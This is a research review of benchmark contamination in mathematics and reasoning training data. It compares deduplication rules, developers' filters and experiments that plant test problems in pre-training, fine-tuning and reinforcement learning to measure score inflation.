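Xin audited sixteen open pools of mathematics problems for RLVR to find out which of these methods a developer should trust when deleting data. The pools include those built for *DAPO* and for DeepScaleR, a small open reasoning model, and hold 1,673,514 items in total. Xin compared these items with the 1,949 problems in six benchmarks: MATH-500 (the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI held out), the GSM8K test split, AMC 2023, and AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026.

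Two of the sixteen pools, the official training splits of GSM8K and MATH, are controls. Xin gives only totals across all sixteen pools. Separate counts for the controls would show how often a problem in an official test split has a near copy in the corresponding training split.

The first of the eight rules removes exact matches. The lexical rule also removes any item that contains at least half of a test problem's thirteen-word runs or has a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7 with the problem. Five similarity rules remove everything the lexical rule does, plus any item whose cosine similarity to a test problem is above a threshold, which ranges from 0.80 to 0.98 across the rules. The judge-based rule removes exact matches and items from pairs that a language model labelled "same" or "subsumes". For pairs that the model did not evaluate, the rule uses strict cut-offs, such as a similarity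 of 0.95 and the same final answer.

Two reviewers then labelled 594 candidate pairs without seeing the similarity scores, the rules' decisions or each other's answers. They agreed on 89% of the pairs, and a third pass settled the other 63. A pair counted as an exposure if the two problems were equivalent or the training item contained solution information specific to the test problem. Changed instances counted as distinct problems. Xin used 448 of the pairs for calibration and held out the other 146, which came from three pools and a separate set of test problems.

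A training item that falsely matches one test problem may still deserve removal because it matches another. Xin therefore drew a second sample of 80 training items, each with at least one candidate match, and had the reviewers check every match. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that the reviewers confirmed, excluding pairs they were unsure about. Recall is the share of confirmed exposures that the rule flagged.

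| Rule | Held-out precision | Held-out recall | Removed from the 80-item sample | Of these, wrongly | Removed from all pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 7% | 0 | – | 82 |
| Lexical | 70% | 30% | 4 | 1 | 1,021 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 59 | 52 | 16,067 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.85 | 28% | 97% | 25 | 19 | 7,701 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 7 | 3 | 2,720 |
| Similarity ≥ 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 5 | 1 | 1,491 |
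| Similarity ≥ 0.98 | 70% | 30% | 4 | 1 | 1,106 |
| Judge-based | 98% | 98% | 6 | 0 | 1,314 |

Exact matching produced no false positives but missed 93% of the exposures. At a threshold of 0.80, the similarity rule missed almost none, but 52 of the 59 sampled items it removed were different problems from those in the test set. Competition mathematics reuses a limited stock of templates, so a different problem built from the same template often looks as similar to a test problem as a reworded copy does.

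A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, partly because Xin built every similarity rule to also remove whatever the lexical rule removes. The similarity rules therefore keep the lexical rule's mistakes at any threshold. At 0.98, the similarity test adds so little that the held-out results are identical to those of the lexical rule alone.

Before the review, Xin had set a target of 90% precision on the calibration sample, counting every uncertain pair as a mistake. The best similarity threshold reached 21%. The judge-based rule also missed the target, at 81%, but it reached 94% on the held-out sample and varied much less between samples than the alternatives. The lexical rule's precision was 18% on the calibration sample and 70% on the held-out sample, so a developer who tests a word-overlap filter on one pool learns little about how precise it will be on another.

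The recall figures have a major limitation because Xin could measure recall only among candidates that the low-compute methods had proposed. If all of those methods missed a heavily reworded test problem, the miss did not lower any rule's measured recall. The 0.80 rule's 99% recall was nearly guaranteed, because the embedding search also used 0.80 as its threshold for proposing pairs.

The judge-based rule removed only six of the 80 sampled items. Reviewers found no mistakes in five of those removals and could not settle the sixth, so the rule's true error rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Its precision on the pairs is better evidence for the rule. Xin also trained no models, so the audit doesn't show how much any of the removals would change a score.

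### How NVIDIA filtered the Nemotron 3.5 data

NVIDIA used a similar filter for its Nemotron 3.5 models (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). The filter reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips text that recurs throughout a dataset. For each sample and benchmark question, it then computes the share of the question's eight- and thirteen-word runs that occur in the sample, and the highest cosine similarity between embeddings of any 512-byte stretch of the sample and any such stretch of the question. Comparing stretches helps the filter find a test question buried in a long prompt, because the question would barely affect an embedding of the whole prompt.

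For each benchmark question, the filter shortlists the 20 samples with the highest combined score, plus the top two on each signal. Pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75 or a word overlap of at least 0.5 go to the judge, Claude Opus 4.6. The judge picks a label and rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give. NVIDIA removes the sample if the label counts as contamination and the rating is 3 or more. The shortlist has a fixed length, so if a question has more copies than the shortlist can hold, some will remain after a single run.

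The labels that count as contamination include "method leakage", which covers a training problem that differs from the test question only in surface details or numbers. The cookie problem with 12 people is an example. Xin's reviewers would have called its removal a mistake, but NVIDIA would remove it if the judge rated the contamination severe enough. Some of Xin's 52 wrong removals might therefore be correct by NVIDIA's standard, so the two projects' error rates are not comparable.

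Nobody knows which problems in a real pool have leaked, so NVIDIA tested the filter on leaks it made itself. It used the questions from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). It altered them in 13 ways, from random typing errors to translation, and produced about 14,000 copies.

| Method alone | Terminal-Bench copies found | GPQA copies found |
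|---|---|---|
| Word overlap ≥ 0.5 | 26% | about a quarter |
| Similarity ≥ 0.85 | 61% | 47% |
| Judge | 88% | 79% |

The three methods together found 97% of the paraphrased Terminal-Bench tasks and 93% of the paraphrased GPQA questions. For translations, the figures were 95% and 79%. For versions that restated the problem in more general terms, they were 74% and 65%, but some of those versions had changed too much to identify the original question.

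The judge falsely flagged only one of 12,763 unaltered questions from other benchmarks. This test used different problems on similar subjects, not altered versions of the test questions, so it was much easier than the one Xin's similarity rules failed.

The real data contained leaks that no string comparison would find. Several MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese, and some of these asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. In other cases, the answer to a test question was an intermediate step in a longer training problem. By contrast, some Terminal-Bench tasks appeared almost word for word inside reinforcement-learning prompts, with different file paths and some set-up instructions added at the start.

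The 30 benchmarks NVIDIA checked don't include GSM8K or AIME, so users who score the models on those tests can't assume that NVIDIA removed the tests' problems.

### Removed items and exposed test problems

Xin's judge-based rule removes 1,314 of 1,673,514 items, or 0.08%. This is the share of the training data a developer would lose. It doesn't show that contamination is low, because score inflation depends on c, the share of the test that leaked.

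The same 0.08% is compatible with a wide range of values of c. If each of the 1,314 items matched a different test problem, they would expose 67% of the 1,949 problems in the six benchmarks. If all of them were copies of a single problem, they would expose 0.05%. The actual share lies between these two figures, and Xin doesn't report it. Some of the items are likely to be repeats, because Xin counts a problem once for every pool it appears in. The removal percentage is especially uninformative for a small test, because 30 items could leak a complete 30-problem AIME set and would make up only 0.002% of the sixteen pools.

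NVIDIA reports that its filter removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data. Of these, 5,878 were for reinforcement learning. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks. The share varied widely by benchmark. Eight had no matches, while MMLU-Pro had 1,254 (about a tenth of its questions) and MATH-500 had matches for a quarter of its questions.

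Suppose NVIDIA had left the matches in and the model had then scored 90% on MATH-500. With c = 0.25, the bound from the previous section puts its accuracy on the clean problems at 87% or more, provided the filter found every leak, so the leak can't have added much to the score. At an observed score of 50%, the bound would be only 33%, so the same leak could have raised the score far more.

The highest exposure figures come from *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a pool of difficult mathematics problems for RLVR. The researchers started with about 2.9 million raw questions, taken only from the training splits of open datasets. For each question, they used embeddings to retrieve the five most similar benchmark problems, and a language model judged whether any was identical or a paraphrase. Before cleaning, the raw data contained matches for 90% of the problems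 in AIME 2024 and in AMC 2023, 77% of those in MATH-500, and about a third of those in Minerva Math and in OlympiadBench. The researchers removed the matches before releasing the pool.

These percentages probably overestimate how many test problems were in the data. He and colleagues give two example matches, and neither is a copy. One pairs an AIME problem about paths on an 8×8 grid that change direction exactly four times with a forum question about counting all routes through a 20×20 grid. The other pairs two puzzles about the largest sum that certain coins can't make, with different coins in each. Xin's reviewers would have had to call such pairs changed instances or related problems. If many of the matches were like these, the judge applied a much looser standard than "identical or a paraphrase".

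### How pools inherit problems from one another

Most of MATH-500 was found in data that came only from training splits, which needs explaining even if the overlap is heavily discounted. Part of the explanation is that new pools are largely made from old ones. According to Xin, the ATLAS study by Huang and colleagues (2026) traced 1.45 million RLVR problems to twenty original sources and found that most released datasets are variants of a small shared stock. Huang and colleagues then used this lineage to build a cleaner pool called DAPO++.

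By Xin's own count, the 1,673,514 items contain only 1,197,691 distinct texts, so at least 28% of the entries repeat a problem from another of the sixteen pools. This figure includes only repeats that are identical after normalisation, so the real overlap is presumably larger.

He and colleagues compared their pool, DeepMath-103K, with several others, treating two problems as the same if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.98. About 83,000 of its problems appeared in none of the others. Most of them came from discussions on a mathematics forum, which other developers had used less. The other pools, including those of DeepScaleR and DAPO, had very similar distributions of problems despite their different developers. He and colleagues attribute this to shared sources such as AIME, whose problems are already in a convenient format.

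Because of this shared ancestry, the same leak in several pools is not several independent mistakes. He et al. checked six pools for problems whose text was more than 90% similar to a MATH-500 problem, based on the number of characters one would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other. Most of the pools had some, but DeepMath-103K had none. Like other string comparisons, this check can match problems that differ only in a number. The cookie problem with 12 people, for example, is over 99% similar to the original.

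Developers sometimes add test problems to a training pool deliberately. *Concise-9B* included 3,000 questions from the MMLU test split in its pool. This is harmless for anyone who doesn't report an MMLU score on those questions, but it led to the overlap with MMLU-Pro described earlier.

Two official-looking splits of MATH are in circulation, the original and one in which OpenAI researchers moved all but 500 of the test problems into training. Each split is sound on its own, but test problems can end up in the training data when someone takes the training set from one split and the test set from the other, or ignores both splits.

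| Training data | Test | Test problems in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original training split (7,500) | Original test split (5,000) | 0 |
| Original training split (7,500) | MATH-500 | 0 |
| OpenAI's training split (12,000) | MATH-500 | 0 |
| OpenAI's training split (12,000) | Original test split (5,000) | 4,500 |
| All of MATH (12,500) | MATH-500 | 500 |
| All of MATH except a different random 500 from the original test split | MATH-500 | about 450 |

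(The zeros ignore twins, which can sit on both sides of either split.)

In the fourth row, 90% of the test has leaked. A model that solves 60% of fresh problems and 95% of those it has trained on would score 91.5%. This can happen without anyone doing anything obviously wrong, if one developer trains the model on a file labelled "MATH train", another evaluates it on a file labelled "MATH test", and the two files come from different train/test splits of the dataset.

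The problem in the last row is easy to overlook. A team that sets aside its own 500 test problems and trains on everything else has a clean test for its own models. But if it publishes the training data, anyone who uses that data and reports a MATH-500 score has trained on about nine-tenths of the test.

Mixed splits, web copies, or near copies could each explain much of the MATH-500 overlap that He and colleagues found, and their figures don't show how much came from each.

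### Searching the data of Olmo 3

Most developers don't release their training data, so outsiders can't search it, but Olmo 3's data is public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for problems from four benchmarks in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pre-training data and in all the data for three later stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training (in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning.

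The study defined semantic duplicates broadly, counting any training item that would teach a model enough to solve the test problem, including harder problems that contain it. For each test problem in two programming benchmarks, the study took up to 100 similar items from each of five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash classified the pairs, and Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger language model, rechecked the flagged ones to determine whether the training item supplied the algorithm that the test problem needs.

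By this standard, every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of 468 competition problems from CodeForces. These figures cover all the stages that Spiesberger and colleagues searched, and the reinforcement-learning data accounts for only part of them. The figures also depend on how many of each problem's closest matches are checked. For CodeForces, only 28% of problems had a duplicate as their single closest match.

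The 100% figure for MBPP is limited evidence of contamination, because simple exercises can match code in a training pool even if nobody copied the benchmark. One exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain. A duplicate of a competition problem that depends on an unusual idea is stronger evidence that the test has lost its value.

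Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they didn't check matches further down the list and searched only 1% of the pre-training data. They also labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces cases in which the test problem was part of a larger training problem. But false alarms raise the figures, and even a low rate can have a large effect because a test problem counts as exposed if just one of its several hundred pairs is accepted as a duplicate. With 500 pairs per problem, one false alarm in every 500 pairs and independent errors, 63% of test problems with no real duplicate would appear to have one. The first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the hand-labelled non-duplicates, so the percentages depend heavily on how strictly the second judge filtered out false alarms.

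Ordinary filters caught very few of the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several developers' published methods and applied them to the pairs they had confirmed. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all of them together removed 11% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. This fits Xin's finding that exact matching catches 7% of exposures in mathematics, although the definitions differ. Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned models on such duplicates to measure the effect on scores.

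Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of test problems, which they could identify without a judge. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the 1,000 puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark in which the solver uses clues to work out which attributes belong to which person. Among puzzles with a grid of 4×4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. (Spiesberger and colleagues also give 70% for the whole benchmark, but their own total shows that it applies only to the larger puzzles.) The Olmo developers had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model and have since fixed the error, according to Spiesberger and colleagues.

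Any n-gram filter run properly on this data would have caught exact copies. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes such a filter, but its developers concentrated on midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. The reinforcement-learning data may have received less attention as a result, though this is a guess. Filters can also fail unnoticed. An early version of the Olmo filter missed copies of one reading test because of a preprocessing error and handled another test incorrectly.

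Spiesberger and colleagues could find the copies only because Olmo 3's developers had published the data, so the finding does not show that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. The researchers warn against punishing developers for that openness.

The effect of the copies on the score is uncertain. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic accuracy was 18% after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the preference data, so they attribute the first rise to better general reasoning. They think the second rise was probably due to training on test problems. But accuracy rose 10.4 points in preference training without copies, so the later 4.5-point rise could also have happened without them.

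If the copies accounted for all 4.5 points, accuracy on the copied puzzles must have risen by about nine points, because they make up half the test. That is possible, but the copies were concentrated among the larger puzzles, which tend to be harder, and the model learns no answers from puzzles it never solves. Comparing copied and uncopied puzzles of the same size, before and after the reinforcement-learning stage, would give a better estimate of the copies' effect.

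## Experiments that plant test problems in training

The effect of the copied ZebraLogic puzzles on Olmo 3 is hard to measure because the model's accuracy might have risen without them. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by training two models in the same way but deliberately adding test problems to the training data of only one. Any difference between their scores, apart from random variation, is the effect of the added problems.

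A leak can raise a score without making it misleading. If accuracy rises only on the leaked problems, the score overstates how well the model solves new ones. If it rises just as much on unleaked problems from the same benchmark, the model has learned something it can reuse, though possibly only within that benchmark. A good experiment therefore also tests both models on unleaked problems and on a different benchmark.

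### Copies of MATH in pre-training

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test split. Ten copies or fewer barely changed the scores. At around 100 copies, or about 2% of the training text for the largest model, accuracy jumped to near its maximum.

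The gain disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the test problems or changed their numbers. Accuracy dropped to almost zero, the same as for models never trained on the test. But models this small can't solve competition problems anyway, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more capable model would also learn methods from leaked solutions.

The models had reached those high scores by always picking the most probable next token. When they instead sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities (a "temperature" of 1), accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40 for models trained on 1,000 copies. Accuracy fell more on longer solutions, because one wrong token can lead to errors in everything after it. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on 400-token solutions. RLVR often samples rollouts at this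 temperature, so a small model would rarely earn a reward by reciting a long solution from memory.

Training on clean data weakened the effect of contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues tracked the loss on the reference solutions, which is higher when the model assigns them a lower probability. Training on up to 16 times as much fresh web text lowered this loss for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones. Supervised fine-tuning on MATH's training split also raised the loss for models trained on more than ten copies of the test set, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised. It lowered the loss for models trained on fewer copies.

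### A leak that fades and returns

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, used a much smaller dose of contamination and more capable models. They continued pre-training two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and two Gemma3 models (1 and 4 billion) on 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They made a clean and a contaminated version of each model. For the contaminated version, they scattered five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test splits through the first 2 billion tokens. They then trained each version on the benchmarks' official training splits, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, and added no test problems at this stage.

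The contaminated version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored higher than the clean version while it was training on the test problems, then lost its lead over the next 23 billion tokens. At the end of pre-training, there was no consistent gap between the contaminated and clean versions across the four models. The gap returned after either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. It was above 2 points in every case but one and reached 4 points for the smallest model. The gap was larger after supervised fine-tuning than after GRPO in every model except the smallest. A developer who checks for inflated scores only at the end of pre-training could therefore miss contamination that affects scores after further training.

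These gaps are about as small as the design could detect. For a model that solves 60% of GSM8K, Kocyigit and Yildirim's formula gives a 95% interval of about 3.7 points on either side of the measured gap. The formula treats the two versions' results as independent even though both answer the same questions, which probably makes the interval too wide. But it also leaves out variation between training runs, and two clean runs with different random seeds could differ by a point or two.

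The best evidence that the effect is real is that all four contaminated models led on GSM8K after GRPO. If the leak had no effect, this would happen by chance one time in 16. The fine-tuned versions add little independent evidence, because they start from the same pre-trained models.

Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested whether the gains were false by scoring the models on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which they had not planted in the training data. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones on these benchmarks. After GRPO, the contaminated models scored higher on both, though by less than on the leaked benchmarks. They suggest that reinforcement learning helped the models learn more general skills from the leaked data.

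GSMPlus is weak evidence for this because it consists of edited GSM8K problems. A model that remembers the steps for a leaked problem can apply them to an edited version, which takes more than reciting an answer but isn't general mathematical skill. HumanEval is a better test of the claim because it isn't derived from MBPP, but it has only 164 problems. At 50% accuracy, the same formula gives an interval of about 11 points either way, which is too wide to confirm a gap of two or three points.

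Training on 1,319 leaked word problems, repeated five times, is unlikely to have improved general skill in models that had just trained on 6.5 billion tokens of other mathematics. In at least one of the larger GRPO models, the leak appeared to help more on GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as a sign that larger models generalize more from the leak. But general skill should help about equally on both tests, so a larger gain on GSMPlus looks more like noise.

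The prompt layout may be a simpler explanation. The planted problems used the exact layout of the evaluation prompt, which Kocyigit and Yildirim mention as a possible factor. Supervised fine-tuning also used that layout, so the clean and contaminated versions practised it equally. GRPO used a different layout, with tags around the reasoning and the answer, and its rewards for correct formatting added up to more than its reward for a correct answer. After GRPO, only the contaminated version had practised the evaluation layout during the experiment, which could have helped it on any test with that layout. This doesn't explain why there was no gap before GRPO, though. Scoring every model again with a new prompt layout would show how much the layout matters.

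### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues planted leaks during fine-tuning. They split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on copies or semantic duplicates of one half (the "seen" half). They then scored the model on the original problems in both halves. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the reasoning that Olmo 3 was trained to imitate.

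Spiesberger and colleagues used 250 murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark, each with two suspects. A program builds each mystery from a logic tree that sets out facts such as motive and opportunity, and a language model turns the tree into a story. To make semantic duplicates, the researchers generated new stories from the same trees, sometimes after altering branches that don't affect the solution. For the ZebraLogic benchmark, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or swapped categories such as colours and shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the exercises and wrote alternative Python solutions.

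| Benchmark and starting score | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Different benchmark, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0% | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, 66.0% | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% → 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% → 49.3–50.7% |
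| MBPP, 46.4% | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, 46.4% | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

The results differed across the three benchmarks. On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on both halves, and training on exact copies helped no more than training on new stories. The model may have learned how the mysteries are put together, since they are all constructed the same way. On MBPP, exact copies helped mostly with the copied exercises, which is consistent with memorisation. Semantic duplicates helped less with those exercises but almost as much with the others, perhaps because varied solutions to an exercise teach more Python than one repeated solution.

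The ZebraLogic results are the hardest to interpret. Exact copies improved the model's scores on both halves of the benchmark, but semantic duplicates did not, and the most heavily altered ones lowered its score by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest this may be because the alterations made the puzzles and their worked answers too unlike the test. The model's earlier reinforcement learning had also included about half of the benchmark, so many of the "unseen" puzzles weren't new to it.

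Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to a related one. Their related benchmarks are too weak to establish that a gain is shallow. For MuSR they used True Detective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A model that can barely do a test may not improve on it even if its reasoning has improved. For ZebraLogic they used ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions. For MBPP they used HumanEval, which is a closer match, and semantic duplicates did raise the HumanEval score.

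#### Why a held-out half can miss the effect

The usual check for inflation, which compares leaked problems with unleaked problems from the same benchmark, can miss most of it. After the model was fine-tuned on exact copies of half of MuSR, its overall score rose by 21.6 points. The model scored 87.9% on the leaked half and 87.3% on the other, so the formula given earlier puts the inflation at 0.5 × (87.9 − 87.3), or 0.3 points. The estimate is this low because the leak also raised accuracy on the other half, which was supposed to serve as the clean baseline.

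Removing the leaked mysteries from the test wouldn't help either, because the model would still score 87.3%. The check works for exact copies of MBPP, where the halves differ by 14 points, but it fails when problems are so similar that training on some prepares the model for the rest.

The MuSR score of 87.3% is still a fair estimate of how often the model can solve new mysteries of this kind. It is misleading when someone takes it as a measure of reasoning about stories in general.

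The experiment also doesn't show that duplicates caused the improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the items in Olmo 3's data that were most similar to MuSR, and accuracy hardly changed. But they had found nothing resembling MuSR in that data, so this comparison is weak evidence. A better comparison would be to fine-tune the model on newly generated mysteries that duplicate none of the test problems. If accuracy on the unseen half also rose by 20 points, the cause would be practice with the format, not contamination.

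#### Leaks at a realistic rate

A fine-tuning set made up entirely of duplicates is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues also diluted them. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR problems, four for each of 125 mysteries. In a third version, the 500 replacements were exact copies. After ten epochs, the runs with semantic duplicates were ahead of the clean runs by these margins:

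| Model | Lead on seen half | Lead on unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

All three leads on the unseen half are statistically significant, but the test accounts only for variation between problems, not between training runs. With Olmo 3, the clean and contaminated runs were level on the unseen half at epoch 5. The clean run then fell by 6.4 points, which is more than half of the contaminated run's final lead. The Qwen results are more convincing because their leads had already appeared by epoch 5.

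The experiment used a duplication rate taken from MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. But MBPP's basic exercises have many natural duplicates, whereas they found none for MuSR. Applying the MBPP rate to 125 mysteries at once also meant that murder mysteries made up 5% of the fine-tuning set. The result is a reasonable guide to what happens when a training set contains a lot of material very similar to a benchmark, but not to how much typical training data raises scores on a typical benchmark.

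### Test problems in the reinforcement-learning pool

Test problems leaked into an RLVR pool could have a much smaller effect than in the experiments so far, because those leaks gave the model text to imitate and an RLVR leak does not.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, compared leaking benchmark questions into supervised fine-tuning with leaking them into reinforcement learning. They used half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, including AIME and GPQA. When they added these questions to supervised fine-tuning, with answers from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after clean fine-tuning. When they kept the fine-tuning clean and added the questions to the GRPO training pool instead, the model averaged 39.7%, compared with 40.5% for a clean pool.

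With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the leak in fine-tuning added 7.4 points and the leak in the GRPO pool added 2.2. Averaged over the two models, the leak in the GRPO pool added less than a point. These results don't rule out a modest effect, because the GRPO runs were short, several of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions, and individual scores moved by more than five points in both directions.

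Other researchers have deliberately trained on test questions to improve models without using answer keys. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each test question 64 times, treated its most common answer as correct, and rewarded rollouts that agreed with it. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. They also trained the same model on the same questions with the true answers, and the two learning curves were close.

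Giving the model the real answers added little to what it gained from the questions alone. Much of that gain may not have come from learning particular problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model on the easiest MATH-500 problems, its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. A model that reaches the limit before answering loses points on problems it could solve, so learning to finish sooner would help on any mathematics test. The method also improved scores on benchmarks other than the one used for training.

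Training on majority-vote answers helps much less when the model starts with low accuracy. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B, whose score rose from 40.8% to 62.1% on MATH-500 but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The most common answer to a very hard puzzle is usually wrong, which limits majority voting. Training with the true answers could have done better, but only on puzzles that the model sometimes solved.

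### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much better a model does after reinforcement learning on the test itself than after reinforcement learning on the official training split. They call the relative difference the Oracle Performance Gap:

gap = (score after training on the test split − score after training on the training split) / score after training on the test split

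Both scores are for the test split. A gap of 10% would mean that the score from honest training is a tenth lower than the score from cheating. Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO for five epochs, with five rollouts per problem. They used MATH, GSM8K, HeadQA (a set of Spanish medical exam questions) and a collection of competition problems that they call DeepScaler.

| Benchmark | Model size | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | Gap |
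|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.2% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 0.00% |
| MATH | 7B | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 1.07% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% | −0.77% |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 55.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% | 0.49% |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

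Training on the test gave almost no advantage. The gap also stayed below 2% when Chen and colleagues tried *DAPO*'s algorithm, a Llama model, three more subjects and different penalties for drifting from the reference model. The gap is probably not exactly zero, because the model trained on the test scored slightly higher in all sixteen of those further comparisons.

For supervised fine-tuning, the gap ranged from about 5% on GSM8K to 36% on DeepScaler. This contrast is less clean than it looks, because the fine-tuning made the models worse. The larger model solved 68.8% of MATH before any training, 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test and 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions from the training split. *Learning on the Job* (2025) found that accuracy can drop close to zero when supervised fine-tuning on a test set begins, and that it takes hundreds of updates to start rising. With Chen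 and colleagues' batch size of 512, five epochs on even the full MATH test split come to only about 50 updates, so their gaps may partly reflect where they stopped. (For HeadQA, the scores after fine-tuning on the test are also identical to the untrained scores for both models, which suggests a copying error.)

#### Two readings of a small gap

Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test splits are too similar. If every test problem closely resembles problems in the training split, then practising on those problems is as good as practising on the test, and the benchmark can't distinguish general skill from familiarity with its templates. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may store little about individual problems and mainly improve general habits, in which case it hardly matters which problems it uses.

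The MATH results favour the second explanation. After five epochs on the test problems, with every reward based on the correct answer, the larger model still got 26% of them wrong. A model memorising the answers should have done better. Training on a random tenth of the training split also worked about as well as training on all of it, which suggests that the model was not learning many separate templates. If the two splits were interchangeable, supervised fine-tuning on the test split should have had little advantage either, although that comparison has the problems already described.

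The GSM8K results look different after accounting for the size of each split. The test split is about a fifth the size of the training split. The smaller model scored 88.0% after training on the test split but only 83.9% after training on a fifth of the training split. For the larger model, the scores were 91.9% and 89.6%. Training on the leaked test therefore added two to four points more than training on about the same number of legitimate problems. The reported gap is close to zero because the extra problems in the full training split made up most of this difference. These are single training runs, but they suggest that models do retain something about the problems they train on during reinforcement learning.

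Both explanations could also be incomplete if both splits were already in the models' pre-training data. Chen and colleagues argue against this because training improved the scores, but training could also have improved the scores of a model that had partly memorized the problems.

Training on a split that shares no templates with the test would help show why the gap between training and test scores is small. The gap should widen if it was small because the splits were similar, and stay small if reinforcement learning stores little about individual problems. Another experiment is to plant a few training problems with wrong reference answers. General skill would not lead a model to those answers, so if it starts giving them more often, it must have learned something about those particular problems. The wrong answers would have to be ones the model already gives occasionally, because otherwise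 no rollout would earn a reward.

It would also help to compare scores on problems used in training with scores on fresh problems of equal difficulty. Chen and colleagues have some such data from models trained on one of five difficulty levels. The larger model trained on the hardest problems beat those trained on other levels by 9.1 points on the problems it had practised, but by only 1.9 points on fresh ones of the same level, as one would expect if it had stored something about individual problems. With the smaller model, however, the lead was 4.9 points on practised problems and 7.5 on fresh ones. The fresh scores come in steps of 2.5 points, which implies only 40 problems per level, too few to settle the question.

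### When practice is legitimate

A developer who trains a model on GSM8K's training split and reports its score on the test split has followed the rules, but the model has had practice that another model may not have had. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish this kind of training from training on the test data. They don't consider it malpractice, but they are concerned that it distorts comparisons between models.

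In the MuSR experiment, training on 125 mysteries raised Olmo 3's score from 66% to about 87%. A model that scored 75% without such training would rank above the original Olmo 3 but below the retrained one, and the leaderboard wouldn't show why. This could happen without a leaked test problem, since training on new mysteries from the same generator might work as well.

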